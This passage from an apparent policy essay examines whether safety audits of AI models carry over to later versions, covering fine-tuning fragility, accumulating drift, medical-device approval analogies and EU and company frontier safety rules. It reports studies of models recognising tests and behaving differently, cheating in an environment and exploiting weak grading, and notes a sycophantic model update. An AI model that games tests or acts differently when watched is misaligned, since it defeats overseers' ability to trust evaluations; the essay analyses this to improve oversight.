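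Bakman and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with specially prepared versions of two open language models, Llama and Mistral. The prepared Llama model responded safely to 95 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but to only about 9 per cent after one training step on 32 harmless examples. The unmodified Llama model stayed at about 97 per cent after the same kind of step. The unmodified Mistral model lost at most 7 percentage points on these requests across the harmless updates they tried.

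The theorem proves that such fragile models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Bakman and colleagues leave open how often fragility arises naturally, though they suspect that milder forms may occur. For most developers, the results on harmless fine-tuning are probably a better guide to what to expect.

The proof rules out relying on an audit solely because the model tested well before an update and the update was small. This matters when a customer fine-tunes an audited model on its own data and cites the developer's safety results for the new version. The proof does not undermine a plan to test each finished version. Bakman and colleagues detected the failures with ordinary black-box tests after the update.

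The theorem also does not rule out audits that examine a model's internal activity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that internal readings taken before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such predictions could help a tester choose questions, but they are far from enough to certify a model.

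### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. In 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail and other serious crimes. The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

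Safety findings are harder to carry over to a successor that recognises tests more often than the audited version did. Anthropic measures this recognition with tools that read a model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that recognition of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

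A small experiment suggests that a minor model update can have a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment where they could cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark.

| Prompt | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Measured improvement |
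|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the added line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The same pair of versions seems to have improved twice as much when the prompt announced the test as when it didn't. Comparing two versions on the same tasks normally cancels many errors, but it doesn't cancel the effect of recognizing a test if that effect is much larger for one version than the other. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from one environment. On less obvious tests, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

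The wider evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness of being tested. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open reasoning models, similar changes had at most a small effect on answers. Kaplan checked for the problem directly and found at least as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but this check could not rule out the problem.

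Premise 4 fails here too, this time because the model can tell test inputs from real ones. Testing the finished successor may not reveal the problem, however many questions the auditor uses. Examining records of real use can help, and so can comparing results from tests that the model can recognise more and less easily. Kaplan also describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. When researchers adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. This method requires access to the weights.

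### How far measured behaviour answers these cases

A defender of carry-over could reply that these cases mostly show the danger of trusting an update because it is small, and that people should rely on the successor's measured behaviour instead. This is right for several of the cases. Tests of the finished model reveal the usual loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, the broad form of emergent misalignment and the failures that Bakman and colleagues produced. None of these requires a full new audit, as long as the tests cover the audited property and include enough of the relevant inputs.

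The reply is weaker for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI measured the finished model but had no test for the property that changed. It also fails when bad behaviour depends on an unusual context or on the model treating a conversation as real use rather than a test. Low measured divergence may then only mean that both versions behave well on the questions the tester chose.

A new audit that repeats the old questions can miss the same problems, so these are weaknesses of testing in general as well as of carry-over. But a full audit also gives people time to explore a model without a script, which checking a successor against a fixed list does not. The expert testers who found GPT-4o slightly off were exploring this way, and they gave the only warning before release. Someone who relies on an older audit could use part of the time saved to explore the successor freely and to run tests based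 on what the update trained it to do.

Anthropic already combines old and new evidence in a similar way. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers, including the company's experience with earlier models and a new assessment of the current ones. The report also lists two limitations: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects. Experience with earlier models gives little protection against either problem if it came from the same kinds of test.

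## How small changes accumulate over many releases

A company that releases a new model every two months will have produced six successors a year after an audit. Each may differ only slightly from the one before, while the sixth differs greatly from the version the auditors tested. How much it can differ depends on whether testers compare each successor with the previous release (a moving reference) or with the audited version, however old it is (a fixed reference). Developers may find a moving reference convenient because they have usually just tested the previous release, but a limit on change that restarts with every release allows much more total change than it seems to.

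### Adding up the steps

In the worst case, total variation distances add up across releases. If each of ten releases is within 0.02 of its predecessor, the tenth is within 0.2 of the audited version, so its failure rate could be up to 20 percentage points higher. The distance reaches 0.2 only if the changes never offset one another, but a guarantee has to cover that case. Caps on maximum divergence also add up. If each of ten releases has a cap of 0.1, the total cap is 1, so a failure could become up to about 2.7 times as common.

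Adding up the KL divergences between successive releases does not give an upper bound on the total divergence. Suppose a failure starts at 1 in 100,000 conversations and doubles with each of ten releases, while nothing else changes. Each release has a KL divergence of at most 0.002 nats from its predecessor, and the ten values sum to 0.004. Yet the tenth release fails in roughly 1 of 100 conversations, about 1,000 times as often as the audited version. Its KL divergence from that version is 0.061 nats, 15 times the sum. A developer could convert each step to total variation with Pinsker's inequality and add the results, but ten steps of 0.02 nats then give an upper bound of 1, which is uninformative because total variation can never exceed 1.

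Performance margins accumulate in the same way. If each release may score up to 10 points below its predecessor, a model that starts at 90 per cent can fall to 40 per cent in five releases. If each release is instead compared with the first version, the score can't fall below 80 per cent. A non-inferiority test makes a 50-point loss unlikely, because a version that is truly 10 points worse would rarely pass. But a version that is 8 points worse will nearly always pass a large test, and five such releases would lose 40 points.

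Comparing each release with the audited version, rather than with the previous release, makes a slow decline easier to detect. If a score falls by half a point per release and chance moves it by 2 points, a comparison of neighbouring releases will probably miss the decline. After ten releases, the score is 5 points below the audited version's, a difference the same test would probably detect.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, so hundreds of updates can take it a long way from where it began. The usual KL penalty in language model training instead measures distance from a fixed reference, the original model. Constrained policy optimization also measures distance from the latest policy, but the amount by which a policy may exceed the cost limit doesn't build up across updates, because the algorithm collects new runs from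 each policy and applies the same limit again. An auditor could also apply the same limit to each release, but would have to measure the audited property every time.

### Bio-creep

A new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial against the current treatment and then become the comparator for the next drug. After several such trials, the approved treatment may be clearly worse than the original, a problem drug researchers call "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether the same could happen to medical software under the plans the FDA had just proposed.

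In the simulations, a company keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program as data on new patients accumulate, and an automatic policy decides which versions to approve. A version is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than 5 points below the reference version's and at least one is higher. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each of two simulations. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

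| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. Each proposal was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but a series of them made both measures worse. In an average run, the policy with a moving reference approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity, while the policy with a fixed reference approved about one and lost 1 point.

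In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. Once the program had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original, so the fixed-reference policy approved about 42 updates and lost much of the earlier gain. A fixed reference limits how far performance can fall below the audited level, but it does not protect later improvements.

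The policy in the last row avoids both problems by requiring a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. It runs the comparisons from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. A bad version can get through only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so running several comparisons doesn't raise the chance of approving a bad version. An error budget also keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to at most 0.2. Each new proposal uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the proposal's test drops out of the 15-round window. A variant of the policy adds to the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous best.

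This caution delays good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole run was about 75 per cent with the error budget and 77 per cent with the moving reference, although both policies ended at about 80 per cent. Feng, Emerson and Simon also found that no automatic policy of this kind could control errors indefinitely without losing a great deal of performance. They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and let the policy approve updates in between. For language models, the equivalent would be a full audit at regular intervals, with safety findings carried over only between audits.

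### When the inputs change as well

These simulations mostly assumed that the patients stayed the same, but even locked software can lose accuracy when its inputs change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a program to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews written in January 2008. Its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 over the following decade. A program that predicted deaths in intensive care also got worse, but more slowly.

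Feng's method lets the software decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty that might represent the burden of asking a doctor instead. It runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from approving every update to always declining, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. Feng proves that the average error will then exceed the penalty by at most a chosen margin, provided that the population doesn't change too quickly. Because performance is compared with a fixed standard rather than with an earlier version, the standard can't gradually loosen over successive updates.

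On the intensive care records, approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075 on Feng's scale. The method gradually approved updates more readily and reached about 0.08. But it needs correct answers for recent cases in every period. A hospital can supply them because it knows which patients died, but the developer of a language model seldom finds out whether a user received good advice.

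### The fixed reference in American device law

In a 510(k) comparison, a company compares its new device with an earlier one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a PCCP, its maker may have changed it several times without a new review. Subsection (c) of the PCCP statute, Section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), allows the company to use only the version that FDA cleared or approved before those changes. Suppose FDA cleared a program with a sensitivity of 90 per cent. A company must compare its new device with that version, whether later updates lowered the program's sensitivity to 85 per cent or raised it to 95.

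The statute also lets FDA authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so the reference is a version that FDA has judged by itself. However, subsection (c) concerns comparisons between devices, and a plan can set its own reference for updates. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared Fibresolve version 2 with the originally authorised version. If the company also compares version 3 with that version, the 10-point margin will not accumulate, though version 3 could lose version 2's small gains.

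Under the ordinary 510(k) route, the device used for comparison can change with each clearance, because a newly cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* traced the ancestors of devices cleared in 2020 and found that the network reached back to the earliest dates in FDA's database. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, so FDA's website has no information about their safety and effectiveness. Six more had no public summaries, and the summaries for the other three contained no clinical data.

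Substantial equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, so later devices can have the same flaws as the predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices name a predicate that has been recalled. Its literature review describes how loose definitions have let FDA clear greatly altered or even new devices as equivalent to old ones.

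Recall figures do not show that these chains make devices more dangerous. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that 97 per cent of those recalled had come through the 510(k) route. Yet devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall. This is probably because premarket approval is for riskier devices, so the comparison is weak evidence about the safety of either route.

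*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* provides more direct evidence on accumulated changes, for devices with premarket approval. Devices that averaged one more supplement (an application to change the device) per year had a 28 per cent higher risk of recall. The changes may have caused some of the recalls, but companies may also change a device more often because it is complicated or already has problems.

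### Using the same test again

A fixed reference encourages companies to keep a fixed test, because comparing every successor with the audited version on the same cases is precise and takes little work. Fibresolve's maker, for example, reused version 1's 300 patients to test version 2. It had trained neither version on them, but it knew version 1's score on them before it developed version 2. If it tests later versions on the same group, it will learn a little from each result about which changes raise the score for these particular patients. It could then unintentionally choose changes that suit them better than patients in general. A version that passes by luck will also pass again on the same cases, whereas testing it on new cases would probably reveal the problem.

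The FDA distinguishes test data, which measure a finished model's performance, from tuning data, which a company uses to compare a few trained models during development. Once a company has used a test set to choose several versions, that test set has in effect become tuning data.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases. The starting model was already the best possible, so any approved change was a mistake. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and used that to choose the next one. Each test allowed a 10 per cent error rate, but the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75 per cent of runs. The tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

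A statistical correction can prevent this, but the simplest one is very strict. Over 15 tests, a developer who reacts to each result might submit any of 32,767 possible candidates. Dividing a total error allowance of 10 per cent equally among them leaves about 0.0003 per cent each. Feng, Pennello and colleagues recover much of the lost statistical power by passing a test's allowance on to later tests when a version is approved, and by accounting for the tendency of similar versions to pass or fail together. In their best method, the developer states in advance how it would update the model. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the easier it is for a good version to pass.

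In a simulation where most updates were beneficial, the simplest correction approved 2 of them on average and the best method approved 5.5, while both kept the chance of any bad approval within 10 per cent. This approach would suit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a company must already describe its retraining in advance.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. The permanent set allows a precise comparison with earlier versions, and the fresh set shows whether an apparent gain holds on other cases. *RADE* also suggests counting the requests on which consecutive versions' outcomes differ, such as when one version answers and the other passes the request to a person. A developer who keeps a record of the audited version's outcomes can also count differences from that version with almost no extra work.

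### How far real models move

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open chat models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance under the paper's simplified model. Of these changes, 47.5 per cent were for the worse.

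Some of the scores show why it matters which earlier generation a model is compared with. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, Gemma's score fell from 44.8 to 35.2 and then to 29.7 per cent. Each fall would be within a 10-point margin against the previous generation, but together they total 15.1 points. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7 to 65.0 per cent and then dropped to 43.0. The third generation was 22 points worse than the second but slightly better than the first.

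The published scores show an average net change of 10.8 points over two generations. The average would have been 16 points if every change had continued in the same direction, and about 11 if the directions had been unrelated. In this sample, changes built up more slowly than in the worst case, but they did not cancel out. Two generations are too few to predict what would happen over ten.

These steps were also larger than many updates. Some generations were bigger models than their predecessors, and most came out several months apart. Fan and colleagues tested only compressed models with up to 12 billion weights, used 200 questions per benchmark, and altered four of the five benchmarks. They recommend that developers attach each score to an exact version and date, and measure it again after any material change.

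Commercial models have also become safer in some releases and less safe in others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 adversarial prompts. Harmful responses became more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, and less common in Mistral's Pixtral models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, so differences between raters may explain part of the change.

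A model may even change without a new name. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change may have caused this, although ordinary variation between replies could have had the same effect.

### Systems that never stop learning

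A system that learns continuously has no separate releases to compare, because its weights change while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason for asking. Over thousands of conversations the assistant learns to refuse less often, although nobody attacked it or decided to change its behaviour. In January 2026 the group wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models.

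Small updates add up quickly when a system learns continuously. If it makes 1,000 updates a day and each moves it by a total variation distance of at most 0.00001, it could be as far as 0.01 from the audited version after one day and 0.1 after ten. No one could test every update, but the developer could save a snapshot each night and compare it with a stored copy of the audited version. To keep users from getting an untested version, the developer could let one copy learn while another serves users, and replace the serving copy only when a snapshot passes. This brings back separate releases and gives up some of the speed that makes continuous learning attractive.

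A system that learns from every conversation may learn from the tests how to pass them. The developer can avoid this by testing a disconnected copy whose weights stay fixed. The problem is harder if each customer's copy learns separately, because a test of one copy is then weak evidence about the others. Two copies that are each within 0.02 of the audited version may be 0.04 apart.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a system has learned and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals survive each batch of updates. These checks could run far more often than behavioural tests and might detect damage before the system's replies change. But researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking a mechanism through continual changes to the weights.

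## Rules that let earlier assessments of general-purpose models stand

The companies that build the most advanced AI models already reuse earlier safety assessments, and the European Union has set detailed conditions for doing so. Under the EU's rules and the companies' own policies, reuse depends mainly on whether the new version is more capable than one that was fully assessed. None of these rules or policies limits how much the two versions' measured behaviour may differ, and the company usually decides whether its own new version qualifies.

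### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet these duties. The European Commission calls the code voluntary and publishes the official text, dated 10 July 2025, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The chapter's drafters said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had written it for only about 5 to 15 companies.

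The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. It could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and can do so for older ones from August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and add protections if it is not. The signatory explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report. Every assessment must cover four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

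### Safe reference models

A signatory can skip some of this work if its new model counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" compared with a "safe reference model". Both labels apply to one risk at a time. A version that is better at programming might need a new outside evaluation for the risk of cyberattacks, while the company still relies on the comparison for the risk of manipulation.

Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for a reference model:

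- It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its report.
- The company has enough information about it. A company's own models automatically meet this condition. Another developer's model meets it if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
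- The company has no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition weakens premise 1 of the carry-over argument, that the audited version has the property, because a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it to the Code's standard. This matters less over time, since few new frontier models score as low as those of mid-2025, but a company could still use an old model as the reference for a small, cheap new one.

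The new model must also meet three conditions:

- After working through the possible risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
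- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, available tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and it has no other good reason to think that the risk has materially increased.

The benchmark condition is a non-inferiority test in reverse, because it limits how much better the successor may be at dangerous tasks. It gives no numerical limit, and its wording is ambiguous. Suppose a cyberattack benchmark has 200 tasks, of which the reference model solves 60 per cent and the successor 65 per cent. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4.5 percentage points to a gain of 14.5.

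If a company could call the gain negligible because the interval includes zero, it would benefit from running small tests. Samwald and colleagues also require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which supports a stricter reading. Under that reading, the company would have to show that even a gain of 14.5 points would not materially raise the risk.

The condition works better for capabilities than for propensities. A model can become more deceptive without scoring higher on any test of skill, so only the third condition could exclude such a change, and that condition mostly concerns differences the company knows about. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so it had no measured difference to report.

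### What the status removes

The main benefit of the status is that the company does not need independent outsiders to evaluate the model before release. After release, it need not give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning or a version with fewer safeguards. It also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model has the status for every identified risk, the company can skip the six-monthly update of the report.

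The company still has to assess the model itself, including through open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and monitor it after release. It must justify its claim that both models meet the conditions in the Model Report, but the AI Office may not receive this justification until release day. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The first official check may therefore happen when people are already using the model.

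A reference model can lose its status, for instance because a serious incident gives the company reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. At Anthropic's recent pace of about one Opus release every two months, three more versions could appear in that time. A company that has found a model's own risks unacceptable may keep it on the market only with restrictions or new protections, but losing a reference does not by itself show that the models relying on it have unacceptable risks.

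### Whether a successor can become a reference

Suppose version B relied on version A, and the company now wants version C to rely on B. Samwald and colleagues do not directly say whether this is allowed. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the "full" assessment. The company could argue that B has, because the rule on external evaluation exempts models with B's status, so B has met every requirement of the Code that applied to it.

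The rule for a lost reference, however, suggests that B cannot serve as a reference. It requires the company to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that a model with the status has not yet undergone them. This reading seems better, and it is also safer. If B could serve as a reference, the reference could change from release to release, and "negligible" gains could add up.

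Even on this reading, a company could later have outsiders evaluate B and then use B as a reference. The AI Office could remove the doubt by stating that every chain must lead directly back to a version that outsiders have evaluated. It could make an exception for companies that searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, a case the Code already allows for.

### When a company must update its report

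Many updates change a model that is already on sale instead of introducing a new one. In these cases the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give several examples:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or tools have changed materially, perhaps through further training or more computing time for each answer.
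- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better evaluation methods have appeared, or new evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If something else, such as an incident, prompts the new assessment, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment and report.

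The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, and update the report if one of them occurs. Brundage and colleagues wanted every audit finding to come with such conditions. The report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This outline is a little like the description of modifications in a PCCP, but it has no test methods or acceptance criteria, and the AI Office does not authorise the planned changes.

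A company must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has triggered one. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk.

### What triggers reassessment at three companies

The three companies with the best-known policies all use a rise in capability as a trigger, but they measure it from different starting points.

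Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, requires a "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes these changes could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risks.

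To check the first condition, Google DeepMind compares the later version with "the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment". That checkpoint stays the reference until the next full assessment, so small gains across versions add up. The comparison covers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. The company may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. It sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level between full assessments.

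A change in propensity alone, however serious, would not meet the first condition. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, separates the main risk assessment from individual releases. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. An internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research requires an analysis within 30 days.

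A Risk Report describes the models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months, unless it was significantly more capable than its predecessors. The report that METR reviewed covered models as of 15 July, nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5.

Comparing a new model with "all" analysed models provides a fixed reference only if small releases come out without their own published analysis. Anthropic accepts an analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. If each card includes one, each release joins the comparison set, and the next release only has to avoid being significantly more capable than the one before it. The company also expects to analyse similar models as a group and justify the grouping.

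Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports. The policy requires outside review when a report covers models that could automate AI research and also withholds information readers need to judge the risk. The company also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not examine whether its conclusions about risk were right.

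OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, borrows directly from the European Code. It lists "similarly safe or safer" status as a reason not to update a Model Report. It also loosens another of the Code's exceptions. The Code excuses a company from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it has the means to do) "have not changed". OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable could therefore meet OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of its framework under the Code, so the full version may be stricter.

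Models covered by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) go through automated evaluations before release. The framework explains that frequent releases require tests that the company can repeat quickly, along with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests work. It also says that OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it updates a model, to decide whether the model needs more protections or a new report.

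A comparison with an earlier model is only useful if the earlier model has stayed the same. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that its scores for previous models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A recent snapshot fairly represents what users would otherwise be using, but if the company audited an older snapshot, the comparison does not show how much the new model differs from the audited one.

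### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic openly relied on an earlier assessment when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. Its policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. The two tests for this were a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) and six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

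Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 was an incremental improvement that met neither test. It ran some automated evaluations anyway and released the model under the same protections as Opus 4. This reasoning was easier to check than a bare judgement because the policy had set thresholds in advance, one for effective compute and one for a period of time. But neither threshold measured behaviour, and an outsider could not calculate effective compute without the company's data.

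Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current policy's test is whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and it gives no multiple of computing power. This lets the company respond to a large gain from a small training run, which a compute threshold would miss, but gives outsiders less to check.

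### Modified models in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in introducing its own. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law lets each large developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, but the developer must describe in its framework how it decides. A developer that chooses a high threshold will have to publish fewer reports, although anyone can read the threshold and criticise it.

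In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to the California law. Both laws focus mainly on disclosure, and neither specifies how similar a successor must be before a developer can rely on an old test result.

The European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 on what counts as a new general-purpose model. If a company keeps developing a model after its main pretraining run, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model. A fine-tuned successor therefore falls under the rules for updating reports, while a newly pretrained one counts as a new model.

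The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. As a rough test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. But computing power is a poor guide to how a modification affects behaviour. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned using only a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so a customer could make such a change without taking on any of a provider's duties. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 43(4) on planned changes, might still apply to the finished product.

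### Connecting the tested version with the one in use

All these rules assume that someone can tell which version a company tested and which one it is running. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined whether the public can do so. It reviewed the documentation of 13 providers, of which seven develop models and six host them for customers. To pass, a provider's public documents had to supply a complete "chain of custody" from the evaluation to the service, with three main links:

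- a version label for the model that the company evaluated
- an identifier that users of the programming interface can see, showing which version is answering them
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation, or narrow what the company claims on the basis of the old one

None of the 13 met the full standard. The study also ran four small tests of live services and found that behaviour could vary with the type of response, the company hosting the model, the language and the date. Services offering DeepSeek V3 behaved differently from one another. One test followed a service for 30 days using settings meant to remove random variation. Because the providers did not publicly link their services to a particular evaluated version, the study could not determine whether new weights, a changed filter or something else had caused the differences.

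The study covered only public documents, so a regulator may know more. The European Code requires a Model Report to describe every version on the market and how their risks and protections differ. But customers do not receive that report, and the company need not publish even a summary if the model has "similarly safe" status. A hospital that built a product on the model would have trouble finding out whether the published safety results applied to its version.

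Providers could supply the first two links with little effort, because they already need to know which version they are running. The third is harder because it requires a company to decide in advance how much change it will accept, and the policies above mostly leave that to later judgement.

### What each rule limits

The table compares what each rule measures and who applies it.

| Rule | What it limits or measures | Starting point for the comparison | Who decides |
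|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly safe status (Samwald and colleagues) | Benchmark scores, which may not rise by more than a negligible amount, and known differences that could raise risk | A safe reference model | The company, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| Report updates under the Code | No numerical distance. The trigger is a material change in the case for accepting the risks | The last Model Report | The company, under AI Office supervision |
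| Google DeepMind | Capability, judged partly from general benchmarks | The last version with a full assessment | The company |
| Anthropic | Capability, by judgement, with a report every three to six months | All models with a published risk analysis | The company, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | Material changes in capability or risk, with a check every six months | The last Model Report | The company |
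| California's SB 53 | No set distance. The trigger is a "substantial" modification | The existing model | The company, by criteria it publishes |
| Commission guidelines on outside modifiers | Computing power, with a threshold of one third | The original model's training | The modifying company, under AI Office supervision |

None of the rules requires a company to compare the versions prompt by prompt or to limit the successor's total distance from the audited version. The benchmark condition in the Code comes closest to such a limit, but it applies only to average scores, which can hide changes on individual prompts.

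### For and against lighter reassessment

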